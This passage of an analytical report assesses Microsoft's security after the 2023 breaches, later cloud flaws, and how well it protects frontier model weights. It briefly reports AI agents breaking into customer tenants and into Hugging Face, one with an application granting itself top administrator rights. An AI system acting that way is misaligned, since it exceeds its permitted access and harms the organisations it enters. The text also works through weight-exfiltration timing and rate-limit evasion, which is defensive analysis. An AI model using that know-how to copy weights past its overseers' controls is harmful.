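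Alex Stamos, then security chief at SentinelOne, a Microsoft competitor, praised the new deputy security chiefs but told TechTarget that he had not yet seen practical or technical improvements. He wanted a detailed account of the Midnight Blizzard breach and of how Microsoft was repairing its systems. Microsoft's January 2024 guide had explained much of the attack, so he was overstating when he said the company had announced the breach "with no details". But Microsoft still had not explained how the intruders took over the old test application.

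Robichaux thought the April 2025 report showed that Microsoft had clearly invested a great deal, but he found it hard to tell from outside whether the program was working. Customers can test some of the results themselves. For example, Practical 365 describes an Entra ID feature that links every action in a session to the original sign-in, so investigators can trace what an intruder did. The Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended this kind of link, and customers can look for it in their own logs.

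Self-reporting also has merit. Microsoft may publish more about its internal security work than any comparable company, and some of its figures are unflattering, such as the 72% rate for on-time cloud repairs. Publishing a figure gives managers a reason to improve it and customers something specific to ask about. If critics treat every weak result as a scandal but ignore companies that publish nothing, other companies will learn not to publish theirs.

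Self-reporting works best when a company cannot easily change the measure after seeing the result. Microsoft could keep writing its own reports and hire an outside firm to check a few figures, including how Microsoft defined them and what it left out. The firm would not need to publish details that could help an attacker.

### Measures that would show lower risk

Each year, an independent red team could test whether the program's protections work together. The team would start with something an intruder might obtain, such as an ordinary employee's laptop or an old test account, and try to reach a fixed set of targets, including executives' mail and the systems that sign tokens. After repairing the weaknesses, Microsoft could publish how many attempts succeeded and how long its staff took to notice them.

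The starting points and targets would have to stay similar from year to year, or the results would be no easier to compare than the current figures. The specialists should also choose some of their own methods, because otherwise Microsoft could prepare for a familiar test.

Microsoft could also measure how long intruders go unnoticed in real incidents and who finds them. Storm-0558 went unnoticed for about a month and Midnight Blizzard for six or seven weeks, and Microsoft itself found only Midnight Blizzard. Two breaches are too few to show a trend, so Microsoft would need to include smaller intrusions above a fixed level of severity. It could then publish the median time to detection and the share of incidents that its own staff found first.

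Both measures can mislead. Discovering an intrusion that began three years earlier would make the median worse, even though finding it was good news, and neither measure counts intrusions that nobody discovers. Microsoft's share of discoveries could also rise because customers had stopped looking. Publishing the number of incidents alongside them would help readers spot these problems, and the red-team results would give some indication of how much Microsoft was still missing.

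## Security failures at Microsoft since September 2024

Outsiders can check little of what Microsoft's progress reports say. Its security failures provide some independent evidence, because researchers, customers and journalists helped uncover several of them. In the first, which began in September 2024, the month of the first full progress report, Microsoft lost some of its customers' security logs.

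### The lost logs of September 2024

Microsoft's cloud services use monitoring agents, small programs that send records of activity to a central store. On September 2, 2024, some of these agents began to freeze. Microsoft had changed its log collection service to fix an unrelated problem, and the change could make an agent freeze if it received a new upload address while still sending data to the old one. The agents kept saving records on their own machines, but they overwrote the oldest records when space ran out, and Microsoft could not recover them. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, a repost of a BleepingComputer article, quotes this explanation from Microsoft's incident review.

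Microsoft noticed the problem on September 5. Two weeks later, its engineers began restarting the agents periodically as a partial workaround, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Some services had gaps in their logs until October 3. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had fixed the problem by undoing a change to the service.

The gaps affected Entra ID's sign-in records and Microsoft Sentinel, a product that security teams use to search for intruders. Microsoft said no attack had caused the failure, and nobody has reported an intrusion that went unnoticed because of it, though customers cannot search the missing records for signs of one. Microsoft did not list Exchange Online among the affected services, so the email-access log that exposed Storm-0558 probably survived.

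Business Insider first reported the incident after seeing a notice Microsoft had sent to customers. Microsoft said it had told everyone affected, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers who had lost data and heard nothing.

The Secure Future Initiative's monitoring objectives cover how long Microsoft keeps logs and how many it gives to customers. A two-year retention rule cannot preserve a record that never reaches the log store. Microsoft could also measure completeness by comparing the number of records its servers create with the number that reach the store, and publish the result.

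### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

Organizations use SharePoint to store and share documents, either in Microsoft's cloud or on their own servers. In May 2025, a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin showed how to break into the version for customers' own servers. He worked for the cybersecurity arm of Viettel, a telecommunications company run by Vietnam's military, and won $100,000 from the organizer, Trend Micro. Microsoft released a fix on July 8, according to a Reuters timeline in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025).

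The fix was incomplete. It tried to filter out malicious web addresses, but attackers could get past the filter with a slight variation, according to heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint*. About ten days later, security companies noticed a surge of attacks. Microsoft issued an emergency update on July 20 and extended it to all supported versions over the next two days. Pearson's *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the first solution had not worked.

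The attackers hit about 100 organizations over that first weekend. Krebs on Security (2025) cited reports that the victims included US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies. Internet scans found 8,000 to 9,000 servers that attackers could in theory have compromised already, most of them in the United States and Germany. The number of actual victims was certainly smaller. Germany's federal security office, for example, found vulnerable servers in government networks but no break-ins.

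Microsoft (2025) attributed attacks to three groups. It described Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon as Chinese state groups that specialize in intellectual property theft and espionage. It had only moderate confidence that the third, Storm-2603, was based in China. On July 18, Storm-2603 began using the flaws to spread ransomware. The Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposed all cyberattacks and objected to accusations made without solid evidence.

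Some attackers also stole machine keys, the secret numbers a SharePoint server uses to confirm that data sent back to it is genuine. They could use these keys to get back in after a customer installed the update, so Microsoft told customers to replace their keys as well. Storm-0558's key theft was so serious for the same reason, though each stolen machine key exposed one organization's servers rather than a whole cloud service.

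#### Whether advance notice leaked

Microsoft dates the first attempts to exploit the SharePoint flaws to July 7, the day before it released the fix. Before such releases, the Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of the flaws so they can prepare defenses. Babu, in *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*, cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was investigating whether a member of the program had leaked the information to Chinese hackers.

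The date fits a leak, but the hackers could also have found the flaw themselves or learned something from the contest in May. Microsoft does not appear to have published the result of its inquiry. Even a proven leak would explain only the earliest attacks, because once the July 8 fix was public, any skilled attacker could study it and look for a way around it.

Trend Micro defended its contest by saying that vendors were responsible for effective and timely patches. It added that "patches will occasionally fail" and that this had happened with SharePoint before. An earlier failure would have been a reason to test this patch thoroughly.

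The Secure Future Initiative only partly addressed the problem. Its principle of secure design applies to every product, but its objective of faster repairs concerns flaws in Microsoft's cloud. None of the main objectives announced in May 2024 required Microsoft to check that a fix for customers' own servers would still work if attackers slightly changed their method. The cloud version of SharePoint was unaffected, which Microsoft could cite as a reason for customers to move to the cloud, although the Storm-0558 breach had affected only customers whose mail was already there.

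### The Entra ID flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema reported

On July 14, 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema told Microsoft about a flaw that let him act as any user in almost any organization's Entra ID tenant. No other known flaw since 2023 has come as close to repeating the conditions of the Storm-0558 breach.

Microsoft's services sometimes need to act for a user in another service. For example, when an administrator creates certain groups in Exchange Online, Exchange also has to create them in Entra ID. An old Microsoft system issued Actor tokens for such tasks. Mollema (2025) explained in *One Token to rule them all* that one Actor token let a service impersonate anyone in a tenant for 24 hours. Nobody could cancel the token during that time, and customers' sign-in policies did not apply to it.

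These powers were supposed to apply only within one tenant, but Azure AD Graph, an old interface for reading and changing Entra ID's directory, failed to check which tenant a token came from. An attacker could have obtained a token in their own tenant and used it in someone else's. For example, they could have impersonated a foreign ministry's top administrator, created new accounts and read the ministry's mail.

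In 2023 Exchange Online had likewise accepted a validly signed token without checking whether the signer had authority over the account. Storm-0558 needed a stolen key to exploit that mistake, whereas Microsoft's own system had issued and signed the token Mollema used. Better key storage, where Microsoft has reported the most progress, would therefore not have stopped Mollema.

Separate keys might have helped contain an attack, though. Microsoft's clouds for particular governments sign tokens with their own keys, so Mollema thought it unlikely that an attacker in the public cloud could have reached those clouds, but he had no tenant there to test this. His reasoning supports the Cyber Safety Review Board's advice to limit how many customers each key covers.

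Microsoft searched its internal records and found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw. Customers had no good way to check this themselves, because their logs did not show when Microsoft issued an Actor token or when an intruder used one to read the directory. The logs usually showed changes an intruder made, but under the name of a real administrator. Mollema and two colleagues noticed that these entries paired the administrator's address with the name of a Microsoft service, and Mollema published a search that customers could use to find them.

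Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide on July 17, three days after Mollema reported it. On August 6 it stopped customers' tenants from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface, and on September 4 it published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241. The response was fast and thorough, and Mollema thanked the staff who had looked for similar mistakes elsewhere. Neither he nor Microsoft has said how long the flaw had existed.

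The Secure Future Initiative's objectives on checking tokens and removing outdated systems directly covered this kind of failure. Microsoft was already retiring Azure AD Graph but had not finished when Mollema found the flaw, and extended access to it ended on August 31, Biometric Update reported. Microsoft also announced that it was rapidly retiring the underlying protocols, according to Maruccia in *Microsoft patches critical Entra ID flaws that endangered millions of tenants*. Mollema complained that the company had not disclosed how many of its services still used Actor tokens.

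### Severe cloud flaws in August and September 2026

In August 2026 Microsoft disclosed five cloud flaws with the maximum severity score of 10, according to Clubic's *Microsoft corrige cinq failles de gravité maximale dans ses services cloud*. Two affected Azure Arc, which manages computers outside Microsoft's cloud, and the other three affected Entra ID, Exchange Online and a database service. Microsoft fixed all five itself, so customers had nothing to install.

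The Entra ID flaw could have let an attacker without an account run their own code on the service. Microsoft's researchers found it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Other serious Entra ID flaws became public at about the same time, including one listed in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62869* (2026) and two more in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-62916* (2026) and *CVE-2026-83941* (2026):

| Entra ID flaw | Published in 2026 | What went wrong | Severity |
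|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-62869 | August 11 | Entra ID did not adequately verify that data was authentic | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-69836 | August 20 | Entra ID processed untrusted data in a way that could run an attacker's code | 10.0 |
| CVE-2026-62916 | September | An attacker could bypass sign-in by another route | 9.1 |
| CVE-2026-83941 | September | Entra ID did not check whether a user had permission | 9.9 |

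Three of the four involve missing or inadequate checks on identity, authenticity or permission, the same broad area as the 2023 and 2025 flaws. The public advisories are too brief to show whether the causes were similar or how long the flaws had existed.

On August 20, Microsoft mistakenly announced that attackers were already exploiting the most severe flaw. The next day Microsoft (2026) changed the notice's entry on exploitation to "No" and wrote that nobody had exploited the flaw. By then France's government computer emergency team had issued an alert. SC Media quoted several security specialists who assumed the attacks were real and urged customers to search for intruders.

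Microsoft did not immediately explain the change but later told BleepingComputer that the original entry had been an error. The correction took one day, a clear improvement on the six months Microsoft had taken to correct its crash-dump post. But security teams still lost time because of the error, and customers had to accept Microsoft's word on whether attackers had used the flaw. The initiative aims, among other things, to make Microsoft's public statements more accurate.

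### The Entra Connect Health breach

Attackers did exploit a less dramatic flaw that year in Entra Connect Health, a cloud service that helps administrators monitor the sign-in servers in their own buildings. Microsoft introduced the flaw into the service's programming interface with a change on July 23, 2026. It discovered the flaw 109 days later, on November 9, and fixed it on November 19. The next day, it finished an investigation that found intruders had read customers' data.

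The intruders obtained the email addresses of organizations' technical contacts and details such as the tenant's name, number and license type, and when it had last synchronized its accounts. They did not get passwords, tokens, valid keys or maps of internal servers, according to the customer notice quoted in Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data*. Head Topics' *Entra* (2026) reported that in some cases they could also read an expired certificate for an internal service that Microsoft had shut down in late 2024.

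The flaw could also have allowed changes to some monitoring settings, according to Gerke's *Microsoft räumt Datenabfluss ein*. Microsoft found no unauthorized changes but advised customers to check.

The main danger is phishing. An administrator might trust a message about a failed synchronization if it included the correct tenant name and was sent to an address that few outsiders knew. Microsoft recommended phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for any technical contact with administrator rights. It also released a script that shows customers what information about them the service could have revealed.

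Microsoft has not disclosed who the intruders were, how many tenants they looked at or when they started. The flaw went unnoticed for 109 days, but the intrusion may have been much shorter. It may also have continued after November 9, since Microsoft took ten more days to fix the flaw. Microsoft fixed Mollema's flaw in three days, but that flaw was far more dangerous and Mollema had reported it in detail.

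The flaw came from a new change, so removing old systems would not have prevented this breach. If the change went through one of the initiative's standard build pipelines, the built-in security checks missed the problem. Automated scanners are good at spotting dangerous patterns in code but often cannot determine who should have access to particular data. A test that signs in as one customer and requests another customer's data might have caught the flaw.

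The initiative's objective on detecting unusual activity also applied. If the intruders accessed many tenants in turn, a rule to detect this could have raised an alarm much earlier. But Microsoft has published too little about the pattern of access to show whether this was possible.

An administrator who posted the notice on Reddit pointed out that the flaw had no public advisory or CVE number. Since 2024 Microsoft has published critical cloud flaws even when customers do not need to act, but it may not have rated this one critical. If so, that policy explains why, in 2026, Microsoft published an entry for a severity-10 flaw that nobody is known to have exploited but sent only private notices about one that intruders had used.

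### Attacks through customers and suppliers

Many attacks on Microsoft's customers do not involve a failure in Microsoft's own systems. In May, Microsoft (2026) described how a group it calls Storm-2949 tricked selected employees of a customer into giving up their Entra ID credentials, then used those credentials to take over the customer's cloud systems. Entra ID accepted the attackers' sign-ins because the credentials were real. Phishing-resistant sign-in can often prevent this, but the customer has to require it.

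In a larger campaign that fall, Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, gained control of several cloud applications belonging to ConnectWise, a supplier of software for managing other companies' computers. Customers had already given these OAuth applications access to their tenants for purposes such as backup, so the group could enter those tenants by signing in as the applications. Nobody has publicly established how it stole the applications' credentials.

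Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the campaign to Storm-0940 on October 21. The group ran the campaign with ARTEX, an open-source system in which AI agents carry out simulated attacks with little human help. The agents tried to enter more than 2,250 tenants. In some cases they gained high-level access in less than three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

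The security firm Huntress found successful sign-ins at more than 300 tenants. In one of them, an application gave itself the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra ID. The agents also made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organizations. All of them failed, and almost 98% hit account lockouts. Midnight Blizzard had gained access by password guessing in 2023, but the agents gained it with stolen application credentials.

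ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on October 15 and found the unauthorized access to its applications two days later. It took several cloud services offline and on October 22 began restoring its backup service in stages, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

Microsoft said the Storm-0940 campaign did not result from a compromise of its systems or a flaw in its products, which is fair on the public evidence. The campaign attacked Microsoft's customers, so it is poor evidence of how well Microsoft protects itself. In the Midnight Blizzard breach, by contrast, the neglected application and the excessive permissions were Microsoft's own.

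Microsoft may still bear some responsibility for what an application does after a customer approves it, because Microsoft decides what approved applications can do. It could require a person to confirm before any application gave itself an administrator role. This would break some automated tools, as safer defaults often do. Andrew Harris made a similar argument in 2017, when he urged Microsoft to protect customers from a danger that it did not classify as a product flaw.

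### What a list of incidents can show

The four main failures differ in ways that a simple count would hide:

| Failure | Who found it | Repair | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost logs, 2024 | Microsoft | Partial workaround about two weeks after discovery | Permanent gaps in some customers' records |
| SharePoint, 2025 | A contest researcher | First fix failed; emergency update 12 days later | About 100 organizations attacked in the first weekend |
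| Actor tokens, 2025 | An outside researcher | Three days after his report | None found |
| Entra Connect Health, 2026 | Microsoft | Ten days after discovery | Contact addresses and tenant details read by intruders |

This list includes only incidents that somebody discovered and made public, so it underrepresents those that are hard to detect or easy to conceal. A flaw that leaves no trace in customers' logs is less likely to appear than one that crashes their servers. An incident confined to Microsoft's internal network may never become known, whereas one that requires the company to notify thousands of administrators is hard to keep quiet. The list also omits serious risks that never led to a known breach, such as the use of digital escorts to supervise engineers in China.

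When a company gets better at finding flaws and discloses more of them, its security record looks worse. Microsoft's own researchers found the severity-10 flaw in Entra ID, and some of the critical cloud flaws it disclosed in 2026 might have stayed private a few years earlier. The cluster of flaws in August and September could mean that Entra ID was in poor condition, that Microsoft was searching it harder, or both.

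Counts of disclosed flaws are also hard to compare between companies. A cloud provider that disclosed only two flaws might have safer software, or it might have looked less carefully or told customers less. Microsoft also has unusually many customers and products, so it would probably have more incidents than a smaller company with equally good security. Severity scores do not solve this, because they estimate what an attacker could do with a flaw, not whether anyone exploited it.

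The list is more useful for testing specific claims, because one serious counterexample is enough to show that a protection has gaps. The flaw Mollema found in July 2025 showed gaps in Microsoft's token checks. The incomplete SharePoint fix showed that Microsoft's testing could miss a failed repair, even for a flaw the company had known about since May. Neither case shows how often such mistakes happen.

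No one has publicly reported another theft of a Microsoft signing key since the Storm-0558 breach. This is weaker evidence that the new protections work, because a recent theft could remain hidden for years. If Storm-0558 took the 2016 key during its 2021 intrusion, as Microsoft suspects, about two years passed before the State Department noticed anything wrong. With a similar delay, a theft in 2025 or 2026 would not come to light until 2027 or 2028.

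## Microsoft as a holder of frontier model weights

Microsoft develops its own AI models and runs other companies' models in its data centers. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, could run the model on their own machines without Microsoft's permission. A stolen copy could stay hidden for years, as a stolen signing key can.

### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft's AI division, led by Mustafa Suleyman, gives its models the prefix MAI. In 2026 it released its first reasoning model, which has about 1 trillion parameters, according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) rated it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, based on the published benchmarks. If so, a thief would gain little by stealing the Microsoft model's weights.

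Microsoft's later models are more tempting targets for theft. In November 2026 it announced MAI Code 2, which it said delivered 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the cost. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* noted that such comparisons relied on selected benchmarks, and that Microsoft was also developing a general-purpose frontier model. In April 2026, TNW's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet* reported Suleyman's estimate that frontier-class language models were another year or two away.

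Microsoft also announced a model for finding software flaws and planned to offer it only to a limited group of customers, according to The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity* (2026). Criminals could use such a model to find flaws to exploit.

Microsoft plans to license certain weights to trusted customers, according to NetNewsLedger's *Microsoft introduces new AI models for coding and security* (2026), so some weights may soon leave its direct control. If customers can keep copies on their own machines, the safety of those copies will depend on the customers' own security.

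### OpenAI's models

The most valuable weights in Microsoft's data centers probably belong to other companies. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) wrote that an amended agreement kept that date but made the license non-exclusive.

Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 agreement Microsoft would not have access to the weights of at least some models, while The Decoder concluded that Microsoft still had rights to them. The published text fits The Decoder's reading better because it excludes weights from "research IP", a category of confidential methods with an earlier expiry date, and states that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights".

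Research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use, and it is unclear from the text whether Microsoft may have their weights. Lockwood, who summarized the agreement on a personal website, also found the distinction between the two kinds of property unclear.

Where the copies are matters more for security than the license does. Running a model on Azure requires having its weights on machines there, and OpenAI still usually releases its products first on Azure. But Microsoft is not the only host. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, pointed out that OpenAI already had agreements with Amazon's and Google's clouds. A thief needs only one copy, so better security at Microsoft cannot make up for a weakness at another host.

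### Claude and other hosted models

Anthropic's Claude models came to Microsoft's data centers more recently. In April 2026, Claude still ran on Anthropic's infrastructure when customers bought it through Microsoft Foundry, the company's service for using AI models, according to Microsoft documentation cited in *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026). Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Azure's own chips could run the models by June.

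Customers can now choose between the two arrangements, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Anthropic operates the models in both, so in the Azure version it runs the service on machines that Microsoft owns. Neither company says in its announcement whether Microsoft's administrators could read the weights or who holds the keys that decrypt them.

Azure also offers models that nobody needs to steal. One is Mistral Large 3, which Microsoft's *Maia 200* promotes as open-source.

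### What Microsoft has promised

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) contains the company's most detailed public promises about weights. Microsoft first published the framework in February 2025, after joining 15 other AI developers in voluntary safety commitments the year before. It rates a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out destructive cyberattacks, as low, medium, high or critical risk. Stronger security applies at the top two levels:

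- **High risk.** Microsoft encrypts the weights and limits who can reach them. Specialists imitate thieves to test the defenses, which should stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats".
- **Critical risk.** Microsoft expects to require tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It acknowledges that these protections need further work and investment.

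Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough. That is a serious commitment, although Microsoft's own executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops or substantially retrains. It does not explain how Microsoft protects OpenAI's or Anthropic's models when it hosts them unchanged. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a common feature of 12 developers' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But a developer's policy can offer only limited protection when the developer does not control the host's building, network or staff.

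Microsoft has also signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and requires developers to decide which attackers they must be able to stop and to protect unreleased weights accordingly. The chapter exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public, which could matter for Microsoft's first reasoning model.

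Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reported that Microsoft and nine other companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The signatories promised to develop a common approach to evaluating advanced models and to share warnings. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Neither article mentions a standard for protecting model weights.

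### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a US research organization, proposed a scale for weight security in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a developer's defenses should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
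| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

In its framework, Microsoft uses RAND's scale as a benchmark but does not name a level that it meets or intends to meet. Its goal for high-risk models closely resembles SL3. Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard were state groups, so that goal would not cover the kind of attacker that has already broken into Microsoft. The measures for critical-risk models are closer to SL4 or SL5, but Microsoft describes them only as likely.

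The two breaches do not show what security level Microsoft's protection of model weights meets today. Microsoft may protect weights much better than it protected an old test tenant, and it has changed a great deal since 2023. To learn the current level, outsiders would need an independent test of the systems that hold the weights. Microsoft could publish the level the testers confirmed without describing its defenses.

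Microsoft's information about individual models is also incomplete. In its framework, the company promises to publish a model's risk classification, but the *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) gives no risk level for Microsoft's first cybersecurity model and does not discuss protection of its weights. The model may fall outside the framework because it is small. The card reports that an outside tester found no critical problems, but the tester assessed the model's behavior.

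### Stolen access and stolen weights

An attacker can misuse a hosted model without copying its weights. Microsoft says customers can sign in to Claude on Azure with Entra ID. Someone who steals a customer's credentials may therefore be able to send requests to the model at the customer's expense. The host can still monitor the requests, refuse some of them and cut off the account.

A thief with a model's weights could run it outside Microsoft's controls. For example, Microsoft restricts MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to approved customers and monitors how they use it, but neither control would apply to a stolen copy. Microsoft also trained the model to refuse offensive tasks such as deploying malware, though a thief could try to remove the refusals with further training. The model was also trained to forget some dangerous material unrelated to cyber defense. Current methods of this kind mostly suppress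 knowledge without removing it, so a little further training could bring much of it back.

Attackers can also try to reconstruct a model through its normal interface. Microsoft's list of AI threats, which Redmond Magazine (2024) reproduced, defines "model stealing" as inferring or extracting a model's architecture or weights. A related method, distillation, trains an imitation on a model's answers. Protecting the weight files does not stop either method, so providers also need to watch for unusual patterns of requests.

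In January 2024, Microsoft said it had no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had reached its AI systems. This is the closest it has come to a public statement about a theft of model weights. Its framework and the MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card report no theft, but a company would not normally announce one in such documents. The summary of the Secure Future Initiative's July 2026 progress report does not mention model weights.

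### How long a copy takes

A signing key is a few kilobytes, so an intruder can copy it almost instantly. Model weights are far larger. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model such as MAI Thinking 1 would take up a terabyte, and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which has 137 billion parameters, would take up 137 gigabytes.

| Speed at which data leaves | Signing key | 137 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
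|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | Less than a second | 23 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | Less than a second | 1.6 days | 11.6 days |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | Less than a second | 16 days | 116 days |

Developers can store parameters at higher or lower precision, so the actual times could be longer or shorter. A thief could halve the times by compressing each parameter to half a byte before sending it, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

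A limit on outgoing data works only if the defenders find the intruder before the copy is complete. Midnight Blizzard had access to Microsoft's email for up to six or seven weeks. An intruder copying 1 megabyte a second could take 3.6 terabytes in six weeks, enough for three copies of the larger model. To make one copy take longer than six weeks, Microsoft would have to keep the speed below about 0.28 megabytes a second.

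Such a low limit could interfere with normal business. Momentic, a software-testing company, says it serves millions of tokens (short pieces of text, not sign-in tokens) a minute with Claude on Azure. If three million tokens of output left the data center each minute, at about four bytes each, this customer alone would need 0.2 megabytes a second.

Microsoft could instead set a separate limit for each group of machines that runs a copy of the model. But an intruder who controlled 100 groups could take a different part of the model from each and, at 1 megabyte a second per group, copy the whole trillion-parameter model in 2.8 hours. Microsoft would therefore need to watch the total flow as well, and look for data that does not resemble ordinary answers.

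Physical limits are stronger than software settings, because an intruder with administrator rights may be able to change a setting. They are also less convenient, because developers have legitimate reasons to move whole models, such as opening a new data center or supplying a licensed customer. Each exception to the limits creates a fast route out for the weights, so it should require approval from more than one person.

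### Encrypted weights and protected chips

Hardware can protect weights, but not in quite the same way as it protects signing keys. A trillion-parameter model is too large to run inside a hardware security module, and AI chips need the decrypted weights to produce answers. But the module can hold the small key that decrypts the weights, so a thief who copied only the encrypted files could not use them.

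The weights are most exposed while the model is running. Confidential computing, which Microsoft uses for its token-signing machines, can extend to AI chips that support it. The hardware security module would then release the decryption key only to a chip verified to be running approved software. Because a large model runs on many chips at once, the connections between them need protection too.

If Anthropic controlled the key that decrypts Claude's weights, it could run Claude on Azure without trusting Microsoft's administrators with them. Neither company said in its launch announcement whether Anthropic controls the key.

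As with token signing, confidential computing would not stop an intruder who exploited a flaw in the approved software. An insider who can approve new software could also approve a malicious version. Microsoft says that its Azure Integrated HSM better protects AI workloads, but does not explain in the July 2026 summary whether the HSM protects the keys to any model.

### What the two breaches suggest about weights

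Microsoft has not published how it controls staff access to model weights. It uses Entra ID throughout its production systems, so the identity system that protects employees' email probably also protects at least some of the systems that hold models. If so, an intruder who could impersonate the right administrator might reach both.

Storm-0558 got in through an acquired company's laptop in 2021, and a state group looking for weights could similarly target the devices of the few engineers who can read them. The framework's tamper-resistant workstations would help, but Microsoft describes them only as a likely requirement for critical-risk models. Microsoft already requires locked-down devices for access to production, but research systems would remain a risk if it does not count them as production.

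Midnight Blizzard went through a test application, and AI development could leave similar openings because it produces many copies of models. Teams save versions during training and make others for testing and customization. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, for example, is a modified version of a coding model. Someone may forget to delete an old copy or revoke an application's permission to read it. Microsoft has experience finding forgotten tenants and applications, and could search for unneeded copies of models in the same way.

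Microsoft also lacked the records to establish how it had lost its signing key. For model weights, the most useful records would show who opened the files, which machines decrypted them and where large amounts of data went. Microsoft should keep these records for at least as long as a theft could go unnoticed. Its two-year retention rule for identity logs would be a reasonable minimum, but the company has not said whether it applies to systems that hold weights.

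In other respects, stealing weights is harder than stealing a key. The thief has to move far more data and needs expensive computers to run a large model. But MAI-Cyber-1-Flash uses only 5 billion of its parameters at a time, so a stolen copy would be cheaper to run than a frontier model, and more attackers could use it.

The consequences of a theft of model weights could also last much longer. In 2023 Microsoft cut off Storm-0558 by making its services reject the stolen key, but it cannot disable weights on somebody else's computer. Customers are unlikely to notice such a theft. Storm-0558 had to use the key on Microsoft's servers, which let the State Department find traces in its logs, but a thief with a complete model can run it without contacting Microsoft again.

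### Whether a smaller laboratory would be safer

Microsoft has important advantages over a smaller AI laboratory. It designs much of its own infrastructure, tracks state hacking groups around the world, and can assign thousands of engineers to security. The breaches also forced it to replace weak sign-in methods, lock down devices and move keys into hardware. A small company might need years to build comparable protections.

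Many laboratories rent their computers from large cloud providers, so they depend on the provider's security as well as their own. A serious mistake by either company could expose the weights. When Microsoft runs its own model on its own machines, it can at least coordinate every layer of protection.

A small laboratory can keep its weights in fewer places and give fewer people access than Microsoft can. Microsoft has a far larger workforce and a huge number of old and new systems, some of which its security teams overlooked for years. It also has commercial reasons to spread models widely, since it earns money by putting them into products and hosting them for customers, and will soon earn money by licensing the weights.

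AI agents are a new kind of insider that makes weights harder to protect, because they increasingly work with company data and credentials. Suleyman told Reuters that OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had made him focus on safeguards as well as performance. In November 2026, Microsoft launched an initiative with more than 40 organizations to help companies check what agents do (Microsoft, 2026). The initiative may help Microsoft notice when an agent opens files it doesn't need, but it is not designed specifically to protect weights.

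Microsoft's experience probably makes it better than most small laboratories at stopping ordinary criminals and careless insiders. Its advantage against a determined state group is much less certain. A laboratory with a few closely guarded copies of its weights could be safer than a company with hundreds, even if the company had the better security team. Microsoft could strengthen the case for its own security by publishing how many people can read the weights of its most capable models and whether that number is falling.
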